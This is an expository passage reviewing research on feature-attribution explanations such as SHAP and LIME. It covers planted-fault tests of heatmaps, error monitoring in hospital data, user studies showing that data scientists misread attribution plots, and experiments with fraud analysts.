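The driver-monitoring company that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed found a similar fault that nobody had planted. Its engineers had trained one model to detect smiles and another to detect raised cheeks, using the same images with different labels. Heatmaps showed that the cheek detector was responding to the mouth. People tend to raise their cheeks when they smile, so the mouth was a useful guide in the training data, but it could mislead the model when someone did one without the other. The same heatmap would have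 been fine for the smile detector. The engineers recognised the fault because they knew which part of the face each model was supposed to use.

One of the company's remedies was to simplify the final model. It trained separate networks to detect signs such as closed eyes and yawns, and fitted a simple model to their outputs to judge whether the driver was drowsy. Engineers could then see directly how much each sign counted.

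### Attributing the error instead of the prediction

Once the correct answers are known, Shapley values can also divide a model's error among its features. Suppose the lender later learns that the applicant who scored 80 should have scored 50. The squared error is 30² = 900. The baseline score of 20 would also have been 30 points off, so its squared error is 900 too. Income alone gives a score of 50 and a squared error of 0, while low debt alone gives a score of 30 and a squared error of 400.

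If income is added first, it lowers the squared error by 900, and adding debt then raises it by 900. If debt is added first, it lowers the squared error by 500, and adding income then raises it by 500. Averaging the two orders gives −200 for income and +200 for debt. Using both features leaves the error unchanged, but on average income makes this prediction better and debt makes it worse.

Lundberg and colleagues used this idea to monitor a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. They had four years of records from two hospitals, covering 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year and ran it on the next three as if it had been deployed, plotting each feature's effect on the error over time. These plots revealed three problems:

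- As a test, the researchers made operating room 6 appear as room 13, and room 13 as room 6, in the last third of the records. The model's overall error showed no visible change, because those rooms handled only a small share of procedures. In the plot for room 6, the feature switched from reducing the error to increasing it.
- The feature for general anaesthesia suddenly began to cause errors early in the simulated deployment. At one hospital, a fault in the records system had temporarily left the field blank. Nobody had noticed it while cleaning the data.
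- The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, gradually became less useful and finally harmful. It marked patients having a procedure to treat the disorder, and new catheters and specialised staff had made that procedure much quicker.

The second and third problems are stronger evidence than the first because nobody had planted them. The researchers knew to look at room 6, but a hospital would have to decide which of 2,185 plots to examine. It would also need to know how long each operation actually took. A hospital has that information as soon as the operation ends, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults.

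*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes avoiding the wait by monitoring the ordinary attributions for shifts. In its experiments, this gave more insight than monitoring the inputs or the predictions alone. The method can't detect concept shift, in which the relationship between the inputs and the correct answer changes, as it did with the quicker heart procedures. The model kept using that feature in the same way, so the feature's ordinary SHAP values would have given little warning.

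### What happened when researchers planted faults

Reports of faults the tools caught can't show how often they miss one. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault in image classifiers and examined the heatmaps from 15 attribution methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients.

Most of the methods detected a misleading background. The researchers trained a model on images that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The model classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly with no animal in them. The researchers then compared each method's heatmaps with an ideal map that marked only the background, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical maps. LIME scored 0.59 and KernelSHAP 0.58, but two gradient-based methods scored below 0.1.

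The methods were poor at revealing wrong labels. The researchers switched the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared the heatmaps for mislabelled images with those from a model trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This isn't very surprising. If someone labels a dog "bird", the pixels that matter may still be the ones showing the dog, so the heatmap wouldn't obviously reveal the mistake.

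Other faults produced heatmaps that looked normal. When the researchers gave pictures of clothing to a model trained on handwritten digits, many of the heatmaps looked like those from a model trained on clothing, although for most methods the two models' pixel rankings were almost unrelated. Some methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, gave nearly the same heatmap even after the researchers replaced the weights in the network's upper layers with random ones.

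The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw images, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was 3 both for the sound model and for the one that relied on backgrounds. With two simpler gradient methods, the median was 4 for the sound model and 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds, but some participants still recommended the faulty model. Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Users would find it harder to spot wrong predictions in a field where they can't recognise the right answer.

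### Confirming a fault and discovering one

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) separated checking for a fault that an engineer already suspects from finding one that the engineer doesn't. For example, an engineer who suspects that an X-ray model relies on hospital tags can look at X-rays with tags and check whether the heatmap highlights them. Without that suspicion, the engineer may look only at X-rays that have no tags to highlight.

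The researchers trained models to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In some models they planted a shortcut by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the shortcut to other images changed more than 85% of its predictions to that class.

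On images containing a tag or stripes, the four attribution methods the researchers tested highlighted the signal for the faulty models, but also for models that weren't using it. The table gives the results for Integrated Gradients and the tag. A score of 1 would mean that the heatmap matched an ideal map marking only the tag.

| Task | Model relied on the tag | Model did not |
|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
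| Arthritis from knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For dog breeds, the heatmap was almost useless as a test because the tag stood out about equally whether or not the model relied on it. An engineer who saw only the 0.79 would correctly conclude that the model relied on the tag, but would have wrongly concluded the same about the model that did not.

All the methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. Real shortcuts can be even harder to see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that neural networks can infer a person's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't identify the features that reveal it. Someone inspecting a heatmap of such a scan wouldn't recognize the shortcut.

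To simulate an unsuspected fault, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from faulty and sound models on images without the signal. They concluded that the methods failed to reveal the fault, but the evidence for this is not clear-cut. For the hand X-rays, the similarity between the two models' Integrated Gradients maps was 0.35, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which also compares explanations from faulty and sound models, argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. But an engineer usually has only one model, and without a sound one for comparison, it's hard to know that a heatmap is unusual.

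A test with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, is more relevant to practice. They rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, and the researchers warned some of them that the model might rely on shortcuts. For the faulty model, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among those who saw heatmaps, with or without a warning. Heatmaps seem to have made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. The only group whose median fell to 2 had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a model is to a concept, such as a tag, that the user must think of and name.

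Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise people who use attribution to choose inputs containing the suspected signal and to explain the class it is supposed to favour. The user has to know both the signal and the class in advance.

### Recent studies

False alarms have since become a bigger worry. In a well-known success from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a heatmap to show that a horse classifier was relying on a photographer's watermark. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the heatmap would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier hadn't relied on it. They trained three sets of models to distinguish cats from dogs. For one set, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. For another, it appeared on half of each, and for the third it never appeared.

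The first set of models learned the shortcut. Their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But in all three sets, the watermarked area typically got about twice the importance of an average area, even in models trained without watermarks. Whether a test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained only 2% to 3%. The five methods included Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, and their heatmaps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model at all.

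Clark and colleagues conclude that researchers should re-examine earlier successes, since a shortcut found with a heatmap may simply have been eye-catching. This seriously challenges the use of heatmaps as proof, but the study has limits. The researchers ignored the sign of the scores, which might have shown that the watermark pushed predictions toward "dog" only in the first set. They also tested only images, and a column in a table has no bright edges, so the result doesn't carry over directly to SHAP values for a credit model.

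Tests on sound and text have given more encouraging results, mostly for faults the researchers already knew about. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers planted coughs in the training recordings of a model that recognises emotions in speech. Attribution located the coughs with an average score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. In the paper's example, attribution also gave the cough some importance for a model trained on the clean recordings. This may be reasonable, since an unfamiliar noise can affect a model's output, but it could look like a learned shortcut.

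*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that some explanations helped people judge whether a hate-speech model was relying on racial bias. People did better when they saw only the size of each word's score, not its direction. The researchers had asked them specifically about racial bias, so they knew what to look for. Bacha and George (2025) report in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* that conventional attribution failed to expose shortcuts based on small patches in images. They had more success tracing a prediction back to particular regions of particular training images.

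A suspicious score is therefore a reason to run a further test. *UNMASK* (2026) describes one for text classifiers. The test uses examples that contain the suspected cue but don't have the label that usually goes with it, and checks whether the model predicts that label more often than it does when the cue is absent. For the wolf classifier, this would mean counting how many photographs of huskies in snow it called wolves. The test measures the model's predictions, so the result doesn't depend on how conspicuous the snow is in a heatmap.

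### Too many explanations to read

Even a good local explanation covers only one prediction. The engineers at the driver-monitoring company could use heatmaps on tiny datasets to work out why particular videos had produced false smile detections. They also wanted to find out what the false positives had in common across 100 million frames, but couldn't. Looking at each frame's heatmap for one second would take more than three years without a break.

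Averaging works better for tables than for images. The income column contains income in every row, so a lender can average the SHAP values for income over all applicants. The same pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a headrest in the next, so its average score describes neither. The company's vice-president of AI thought combined heatmaps contained little information. The company also discussed using a program to group similar heatmaps, but people would still have had to work out what each group meant.

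Such groups can also be misleading. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, note that a watermark in different corners would probably produce several groups, because grouping depends mostly on position. Their alternative uses a second model to label the parts of each image, such as "mane" or "hooves", and averages the scores for each label. When they planted watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs, "watermark" had the highest average, 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for "mane". In another experiment, they took the list of parts from ChatGPT and edited it by hand, but a shortcut missing from such a list can't appear in the results. A high average for a watermark may also reflect how conspicuous it is, as Clark and colleagues found.

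LIME's developers dealt with the problem through a procedure called submodular pick, which selects a small set of explanations that covers as many important features as possible with little repetition. In the test with religious and atheist posts, people chose the better model more often with these explanations than with randomly selected ones. But the procedure gives more weight to features that matter in many predictions, so it could easily miss a fault that affects only a few.

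Scores for text are easier to combine than scores for images, because the same word can appear in thousands of documents. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), researchers used SHAP to study a language model they had trained to detect phishing emails. From the scores for individual mistakes, they concluded that the model was using a simple and fragile rule of thumb. They suggest adding up SHAP values over thousands of mistakes to rank the words that most often contribute to them. This requires knowing which predictions are mistakes. The model had confidently marked as spam more than 9,800 emails that the dataset labelled legitimate. SHAP could show which words had made the model confident, but someone would still have to read the emails to find out whether the model or the label was wrong.

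## Do data scientists read the output correctly?

Data scientists often misread attribution plots, and can feel confident in their reading while missing a visible fault. The best-known evidence comes from *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), in which Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists work with a faulty dataset and then surveyed 197 more people. Some participants used SHAP, and the others used a generalised additive model (GAM), a glass-box model that adds up values from a separate curve for each feature, so its plots show the model itself.

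### Six planted problems

To find realistic faults, Kaur and colleagues first asked six data scientists at a large technology company what went wrong in their daily work. They then built six common problems into a task based on the 1994 US census, in which a model predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each of the 11 participants received a notebook with the data, a trained model and plots from one tool, along with a printed tutorial. Six used the GAM, and five used SHAP to explain a gradient-boosted tree model with almost the same accuracy as the GAM.

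| Problem | How the researchers built it in | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed age to 38, the average, for 10% of the people with high incomes | 4 of 11 |
| Changes over time | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave one kind of employer three names, such as "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker" | 1 of 11 |
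| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into four bands | 3 of 11 |
| Too little to debug from | Asked for ways to improve the model based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, according to the paper (the counts in the table come to 2.6). The marking was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted, as did a wish to run more tests. The two problems that most people noticed took little skill with plots to spot. Anybody might doubt a model trained on data from 1994, or think that 20 mistakes are too few to learn from. The other four were faults in the data that affected the plots. The 11 participants had 44 chances in total to notice these faults, and did so 11 times.

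They were still confident in their reading. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average ratings were 5.6 for how well they understood the plots and 5.0 for how reasonable the explanations were.

The fault in the age column shows how this can happen. The researchers had moved many high earners to age 38, so the model learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to earn a lot, and its predictions spiked at that age. One GAM user saw the spike, admitted not knowing the reason for it, and decided that it made sense. A SHAP user ran a statistical test on the data, got a result that matched SHAP's for age, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But the test used the same faulty data as the model, so it was bound to find the same pattern. Although both plots described the model correctly, the participants wrongly assumed that the pattern was also true of people's real incomes.

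Two participants had the opposite reaction and gave up on their tool. One of them, a SHAP user, couldn't work out how the package calculated its values, wanted to revisit every earlier answer, and came to doubt that SHAP was an interpretability tool. Kaur and colleagues call the first kind of error misuse and the second disuse. The sessions had too few participants to show whether either is more common with SHAP than with a GAM.

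The balance may also depend on where people work. For a master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) repeated the sessions with ten data scientists at the Dutch bank ING, using data on home-equity credit. Nine of the ten noticed a spike like the one at age 38. They did no better than the earlier group at finding the less visible faults. One noticed the duplicate categories, two noticed the redundant features and one noticed the arbitrary bands. They were also cautious about deploying the model, rating their likelihood of doing so at an average of 2.85 out of 7. Their reasons included its low accuracy and the lack of information about correlations between features. Several wanted to ask the bank's business staff whether the explanations made sense.

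Baghele found more under-use than over-use, but under-use often meant noticing something odd and not investigating it. One GAM user wondered aloud why the curve jumped, then gave the explanation 7 out of 7 both for how well they understood it and for how reasonable it seemed.

### Plots with the wrong feature names

The survey by Kaur and colleagues tested whether people would notice if an explanation was nonsense. The researchers randomly assigned 197 participants, all with some machine learning experience, to the GAM or SHAP. About half of each group saw the real plots. The rest saw global and local explanations with the feature names rearranged so that the least influential features appeared to be the most influential.

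The table gives the direction of each statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | GAM compared with SHAP | Rearranged names compared with real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reading the plots | Higher | No difference |
| Confidence in understanding the plots | Higher | No difference |
| Mental effort | Lower | No difference |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No difference | No difference |
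| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower, but only with rearranged names | Lower for both tools |
| Suspicions about the data, model or tool | No difference | No difference |
| Willingness to deploy the model | No difference | No difference |

The accuracy score came from four multiple-choice questions, such as which feature ranked third in the plot. People can answer such questions correctly even when the feature names are wrong, so it isn't surprising that rearranging the names didn't affect the score. More worryingly, people found the explanations about as reasonable with the wrong names as with the right ones. They did lose some confidence in the model, especially those using the GAM, but this didn't make them less willing to deploy it.

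Across the whole survey, about two thirds of participants favoured deploying the model, although every version had been trained on data with the planted faults. Only 18.3% gave it a low rating for deployment, and 14.2% were neutral. Many participants relied on intuition or on the accuracy figures, and some made up a story to fit the plot. One person who had seen SHAP plots with rearranged feature names wrote that it made sense that a college education, a full-time private-sector job, a spouse and being white predicted a high income. Another, who had seen the real SHAP plots, thought the model was right to favour widowed people because they were more likely to have inherited money.

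The GAM did better in this comparison, but the SHAP group was looking at a different model, because computing SHAP values for the GAM would have taken too long. The comparison was also between two sets of plots, so clearer SHAP plots might have narrowed the gap.

Few people in either group could explain what the numbers meant. One axis of every plot showed a score, labelled "Score" for the GAM and "SHAP value" for SHAP. The researchers asked participants to describe this axis and sorted their answers. The percentages combine users of both tools.

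| Description of the score axis | Plot of one prediction | Plot of one feature | Plot of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the label | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Participants often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the correct answers. For the lending model, this would mean reading the 40 points for income as a credit score of 40. Some participants who only repeated the label may have known more than they wrote, since the survey took about 44 minutes and asked for many written answers. But that can't explain the bottom row, where about half of the participants got the axis wrong. Some participants also hoped that the tools would automatically check for social bias, which neither tool does.

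Experience helped somewhat. People who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable. These last two correlations were weak (−0.17 and −0.27), though the paper calls the first strong. There were clear exceptions to the pattern, such as a participant with two months' experience who was worried by the spike in the late thirties, and one with four years' experience who saw no warning signs in rearranged GAM plots.

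Neither the sessions nor the survey included people working without a tool, so they can't show whether the plots made anyone's understanding worse. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added such a group in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They gave 119 practitioners the same census data with two of the faults, the spike at age 38 and the repeated education column. The control group got a boosted-tree model without ready-made explanation plots. They had to find or write code for any plots they wanted, with hints to help.

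People who received ready-made SHAP or GAM plots spent about a fifth as long on the task as the control group, and their answers about the data and model were 17% less accurate. The time difference alone doesn't show that they were careless, because the control group must have spent some of its extra time writing code. The difference in accuracy is better evidence, and Kaur and colleagues attribute it to satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. People given a finished plot can find a plausible answer almost at once, but they miss what they would have learned about the data by producing the plot themselves.

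### How experts and novices use SHAP

If the problem were only a lack of skill, experts should read SHAP better than novices. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) observed 12 experts and 11 novices as they explored Titanic passenger data and used SHAP to explain a model that predicted who survived. Each participant then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the global and local explanations, using SHAP or any other method they liked.

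The novices scored 80.9% on average and the experts 74.2%. This gap is less than one question out of ten, and Naqvi and colleagues report no significance test for it. The standard deviations were 16.4 and 17.3 points, so the standard error of the difference is about seven points, slightly more than the difference. The result suggests that the experts had no large advantage in reading SHAP, but it doesn't show that novices are better at it. The experts were about as confident as the novices (6.1 and 5.95 out of 7).

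The participants were also a narrow group, aged 21 to 30 and mostly with graduate degrees. To count as an expert, a person generally needed to score at least 67% on an AI literacy test and give an interview that supported the result. The researchers had discarded a first round of recruits after finding that most knew less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the sessions. A data scientist with 20 years' experience might behave differently from these experts.

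The two groups' behavior is more informative than their scores. The novices treated SHAP as the truth about the data. They studied the plots closely, went back to them before answering, and rarely checked them with another method. One novice considered SHAP more accurate than their own intuition. Another remembered a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive the sinking, and was satisfied that an individual prediction fitted this pattern. Women were in fact much more likely to survive, so comparing the two plots did not reveal the misreading.

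The experts started with their own hypotheses and used SHAP to check them, if they used it at all. Many skimmed the plots, wrote their own code, or said they would rather see something simpler, such as a chart of the passengers' ages. This kept them from accepting whatever SHAP produced, but some stopped looking once their first impression seemed right.

Several experts blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model. They noticed signs that the model might have overfitted to a few unusual passengers, so they distrusted SHAP. But if a model has learned something odd, a correct explanation of it should look odd too. Only two experts distinguished the model's faults from SHAP's and saw that SHAP had helped to reveal the faults in the model.

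Part of the experts' distrust came from not knowing what a SHAP value was. One asked whether a value of −0.86 was a slope, like a coefficient in a linear equation, which it is not. Suppose a linear credit model adds two points for every $1,000 of income, and the average income in the background data is $50,000. An applicant who earns $60,000 gets a SHAP value of +20 for income, and one who earns $40,000 gets −20, although the slope is 2 for both. A negative SHAP value means that this applicant's income lowers the score compared with the background. It doesn't show whether more income would raise the score.

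Experts preferred dense plots in which they could compare many passengers and draw their own conclusions, although they complained about the complexity. They distrusted simple bar charts, which the novices liked. Novices found the dense plots cluttered or confusing and tended to misread them early on, but got better at reading them within a session of about an hour.

### What makes the plots hard to read

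Many of these mistakes have ordinary causes in the way the packages label and draw their results.

When SHAP explains a classifier's output in log-odds, a plot may not label the units. Someone who reads a score of 0.5 as 50 percentage points will be badly wrong. In sessions run by Kaur and colleagues, one SHAP user couldn't tell what the values on the plots corresponded to. Another knew what log-odds were but not why SHAP used them, and assumed the developers had a reason.

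Plots of different features or predictions can have different axis ranges. If one axis runs from −1 to 1 and another of the same length runs from −5 to 5, a bar on the second stands for five times the contribution of an equally long bar on the first. One participant called this a cardinal sin of visualisation. Many others didn't notice, and misjudged how much each feature had contributed to a prediction. At ING, a GAM user complained that an axis was marked only at −2, 0 and 2, so people had to guess the values in between.

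**Bar lengths in force plots.** The bars in a force plot lie end to end, so their lengths are harder to compare than those of bars that share a starting line. A SHAP user trying to work out the size of each contribution asked whether they needed calipers. The bars in a waterfall plot don't share a starting point either, but the number beside each one helps.

The usual global bar chart shows the average size of each feature's contributions, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. If income adds 40 points for half the applicants and subtracts 40 for the other half, its bar has a length of 40. A GAM user whom Baghele interviewed thought that such a chart showed only positive effects and couldn't decide whether it was correct. A SHAP user also wanted to see the negative effects. SHAP's summary plot shows them but is more crowded.

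In the 2020 sessions, several participants didn't stop to find out what confusing plots meant, and instead trusted the package because it was public and popular. The person who was unsure about log-odds reasoned this way, and another SHAP user thought that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Popularity is some evidence that the code works, since many users have had the chance to find bugs, but it isn't evidence that a particular person has understood a particular plot. None of the ten data scientists at ING gave popularity as a reason for their answers, so this habit isn't universal.

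### Is LIME easier to read?

A small comparison of LIME and SHAP suggests that people find LIME easier, but the plots may explain much of the difference. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning*, Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2026) trained a language model to find reports of shortcuts in a software system's overall design that will make the system harder to maintain. They showed ten experienced software-engineering researchers some of the model's predictions with explanations from both tools, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5.

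| Quality | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | 4.00 | 2.40 |
| Causality | 4.10 | 3.10 |
| Fairness | 3.80 | 3.20 |
| Transferability | 3.50 | 3.10 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.40 | 3.10 |
| Confidence | 3.70 | 3.50 |
| Interactivity | 3.50 | 3.30 |
| Informativeness | 3.30 | 3.50 |

LIME's lead over SHAP was by far the largest on accessibility, meaning how easily people can understand and use the explanation. SHAP led only on informativeness, by a small margin. Overall, five of the researchers preferred LIME, four preferred SHAP and one found them equally effective.

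The LIME explanations included a bar chart of the most influential words. The SHAP explanations highlighted words in the text, below an axis running from the base value to the predicted probability. One researcher thought the SHAP plot would be much more confusing for someone without machine learning expertise, but found that SHAP's highlighted text gave more insight than LIME's. A developer could also draw SHAP values as a simple bar chart, so the low accessibility score may reflect the plot rather than Shapley values themselves.

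The ratings also record opinions, and Sutoyo and colleagues didn't test whether the researchers had read either explanation correctly. LIME's highest rating was for causality, which the questionnaire described as help in finding possible causal relationships to test further. But LIME describes how the model's output changes when words are removed, so it can't show that a word has anything to do with the cause of a software problem. Both tools sometimes highlighted words such as "from" and "class" that had little to do with software design. All ten participants were academics judging explanations of text, so their preferences may not match those of a bank analyst working with a table of loan applications.

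### Do redesigned interfaces help?

Letting people explore an explanation instead of just looking at it did not make their answers more accurate in the 2024 experiment. Two of the groups used interactive tools, either Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard with a GAM or Google's What-If Tool with SHAP values. Users could compare people in the dataset, change a person's features and look for changes that would reverse a prediction. Kaur and colleagues had expected this to make participants think more carefully and answer more accurately, but participants still settled for inaccurate answers. They also put in more mental effort and rated the tools as less usable.

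Experience with machine learning or interpretability tools did not solve the problem either. People who answered more accurately tended to be more sceptical and less confident, and to give lower usability ratings. Their lower confidence seems to conflict with the 2020 survey, in which people who were more confident that they understood the plots also read them more accurately (correlation 0.49). But the survey's accuracy score measured whether people could pick out what was on a plot, while the later experiment's questions were about the data and the model behind it. People may be rightly confident that they can read a plot but overconfident about what they can conclude from it about the data and the model.

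Naqvi and colleagues suggest that software prompt novices to compare a SHAP plot with the raw data before accepting it, and let experts inspect the details of the calculation. They also suggest that team members write down their readings of a plot separately before discussing them, so that novices don't withhold observations when experts express doubts. They haven't tested these ideas, and the participants in their study worked alone.

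Another approach is to show several explanations of the same model side by side. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that does this with TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME for a random forest. Each feature has a row, divided into ranges of values such as younger and older ages. The colour of a cell shows the average attribution for people in that range, red if it pushes the prediction toward the chosen class and blue if it pushes the prediction away. The size of the square drawn over the colour shows how many of the forest's decision rules involve that range.

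The researchers tried it on a well-known set of 1,000 German credit applicants. All three methods broadly agreed that long loans and large amounts pushed the prediction toward "bad credit risk". They agreed less about age, where TreeSHAP and LIME gave several of the middle and older ranges negative scores and KernelSHAP gave them scores close to zero. For applicants with other instalment plans, the three methods agreed with one another, but the rules showed the opposite effect. An analyst who used only one method would have had no sign that any of these results were in doubt.

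The squares can also mislead. A rule deep inside a tree may apply to very few cases, but it counts as much as a rule that applies to thousands. In a second test, on weather data, the lowest altitude of a weather event appeared in many rules but had little effect on the predictions, so anyone who took its large squares to mean a large influence would have been wrong.

Three specialists, two in visualisation and one in meteorology, tried the interface on the weather data. All three agreed that they could identify the features driving a prediction and that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed that they understood why the model had made a prediction, and the other two were unsure. The meteorologist, who knew less about explanation methods, had trouble connecting the rules with the attribution scores. After the sessions, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues added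 a side-by-side comparison of the predicted classes, which the specialists had asked for. The researchers didn't plant any faults for the specialists to find, so the specialists' belief that they would be less likely to over-trust a model is untested.

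## Do attributions improve the decisions of people who act on predictions?

Many people who see attribution scores at work are deciding what to do about a case, such as whether to block a payment or admit a patient, and have little interest in the model itself. In experiments on fraud and other risk decisions, attributions have often made people more confident without reliably making them more accurate. Much of the clinical research measures whether doctors like an explanation rather than whether it helps them.

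### Eight versions of Shapley values

In the largest of the experiments, by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, 37 people completed 3,735 case reviews. Only five were professional fraud analysts, though about two thirds of the group already knew of Shapley values. The cases came from five datasets, one of real card payments and the others on loans, incomes and health in pregnancy.

For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values, and short reasons generated from those values, such as "Age value of 70 is high". They could also look at the raw data. They then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. The researchers randomly varied which of eight versions of Shapley values participants saw, and included some reviews with no explanation. The versions differ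 in what they substitute for an absent feature.

| Version | Replacement for an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | The average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | Any value in a set range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | Values from other cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | As marginal, but drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
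| Conditional | Values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | Values that would give a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases with certain predictions | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

The numbers in the table are odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a participant would report strong confidence on 50 of 100 reviews without an explanation, the odds are 1. With an odds ratio of 1.5, the odds rise to 1.5, which means 60 reviews out of 100. A participant who started at 20 out of 100 would rise to only 27. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means a decrease. The baseline for accuracy and confidence is reviews without an explanation, and the baseline for clarity is the average explanation.

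No version reliably improved accuracy. Four of the estimates are above 1 and four are below, which is about what one would expect if the explanations made no difference. But the individual estimates are imprecise, so a modest benefit from one particular version is still possible. The highest estimate, for joint-marginal values, is 1.19, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.81 to 1.74. For someone who is normally right 80% of the time, that interval corresponds to an accuracy of 77% to 87%.

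Conditional values, counterfactual values and the mean baseline all clearly raised confidence, with odds ratios of about 1.5 to 1.6. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call the increase consistent, which slightly overstates it, because the other five estimates range from 1.02 to 1.30 and most are hard to distinguish from no effect.

Participants found joint-marginal values the clearest, but these values raised their confidence less than the conditional and counterfactual versions did. They tended to find the zero baseline, uniform and filtered conditional versions confusing. Participants rated clarity with a single click, which shows whether an explanation felt clear but not whether they understood it.

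Developers often compare attribution methods without involving people. One common test removes features in order of their scores and measures how quickly the model's certainty falls, and another adds them back and measures how quickly it rises. The zero baseline did best on the removal test but had the worst clarity rating of all eight versions. The filtered conditional version did best when features were added back and concentrated its scores on the fewest features, yet people found it confusing. When the researchers used these metrics to predict people's ratings case by case, none was positively associated with clarity or confidence. People were less confident when the scores were concentrated on a few features, although developers commonly assume that short explanations are easier to use. The metrics may still be useful for checking whether scores match the model, but a team can't use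 them to choose the version its analysts will find clearest.

### How a more realistic test changed an earlier result

In two earlier experiments, the same three professional fraud analysts reviewed real payments to a large online retailer. The retailer's random forest automatically approved payments with low risk scores and blocked those with high ones, leaving the analysts to review those in between, where the model was least certain.

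Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, first showed the analysts only the transaction data, then added the model's score, and finally added an explanation of the score from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter (the Saabas method for trees). Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' real work.

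| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
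| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Data, score and random features | | | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | | | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the 2021 results, the analysts were faster with the score alone but did no better than chance. With the score and explanations, they recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as a significant gain, which doesn't match the tests in the original paper.

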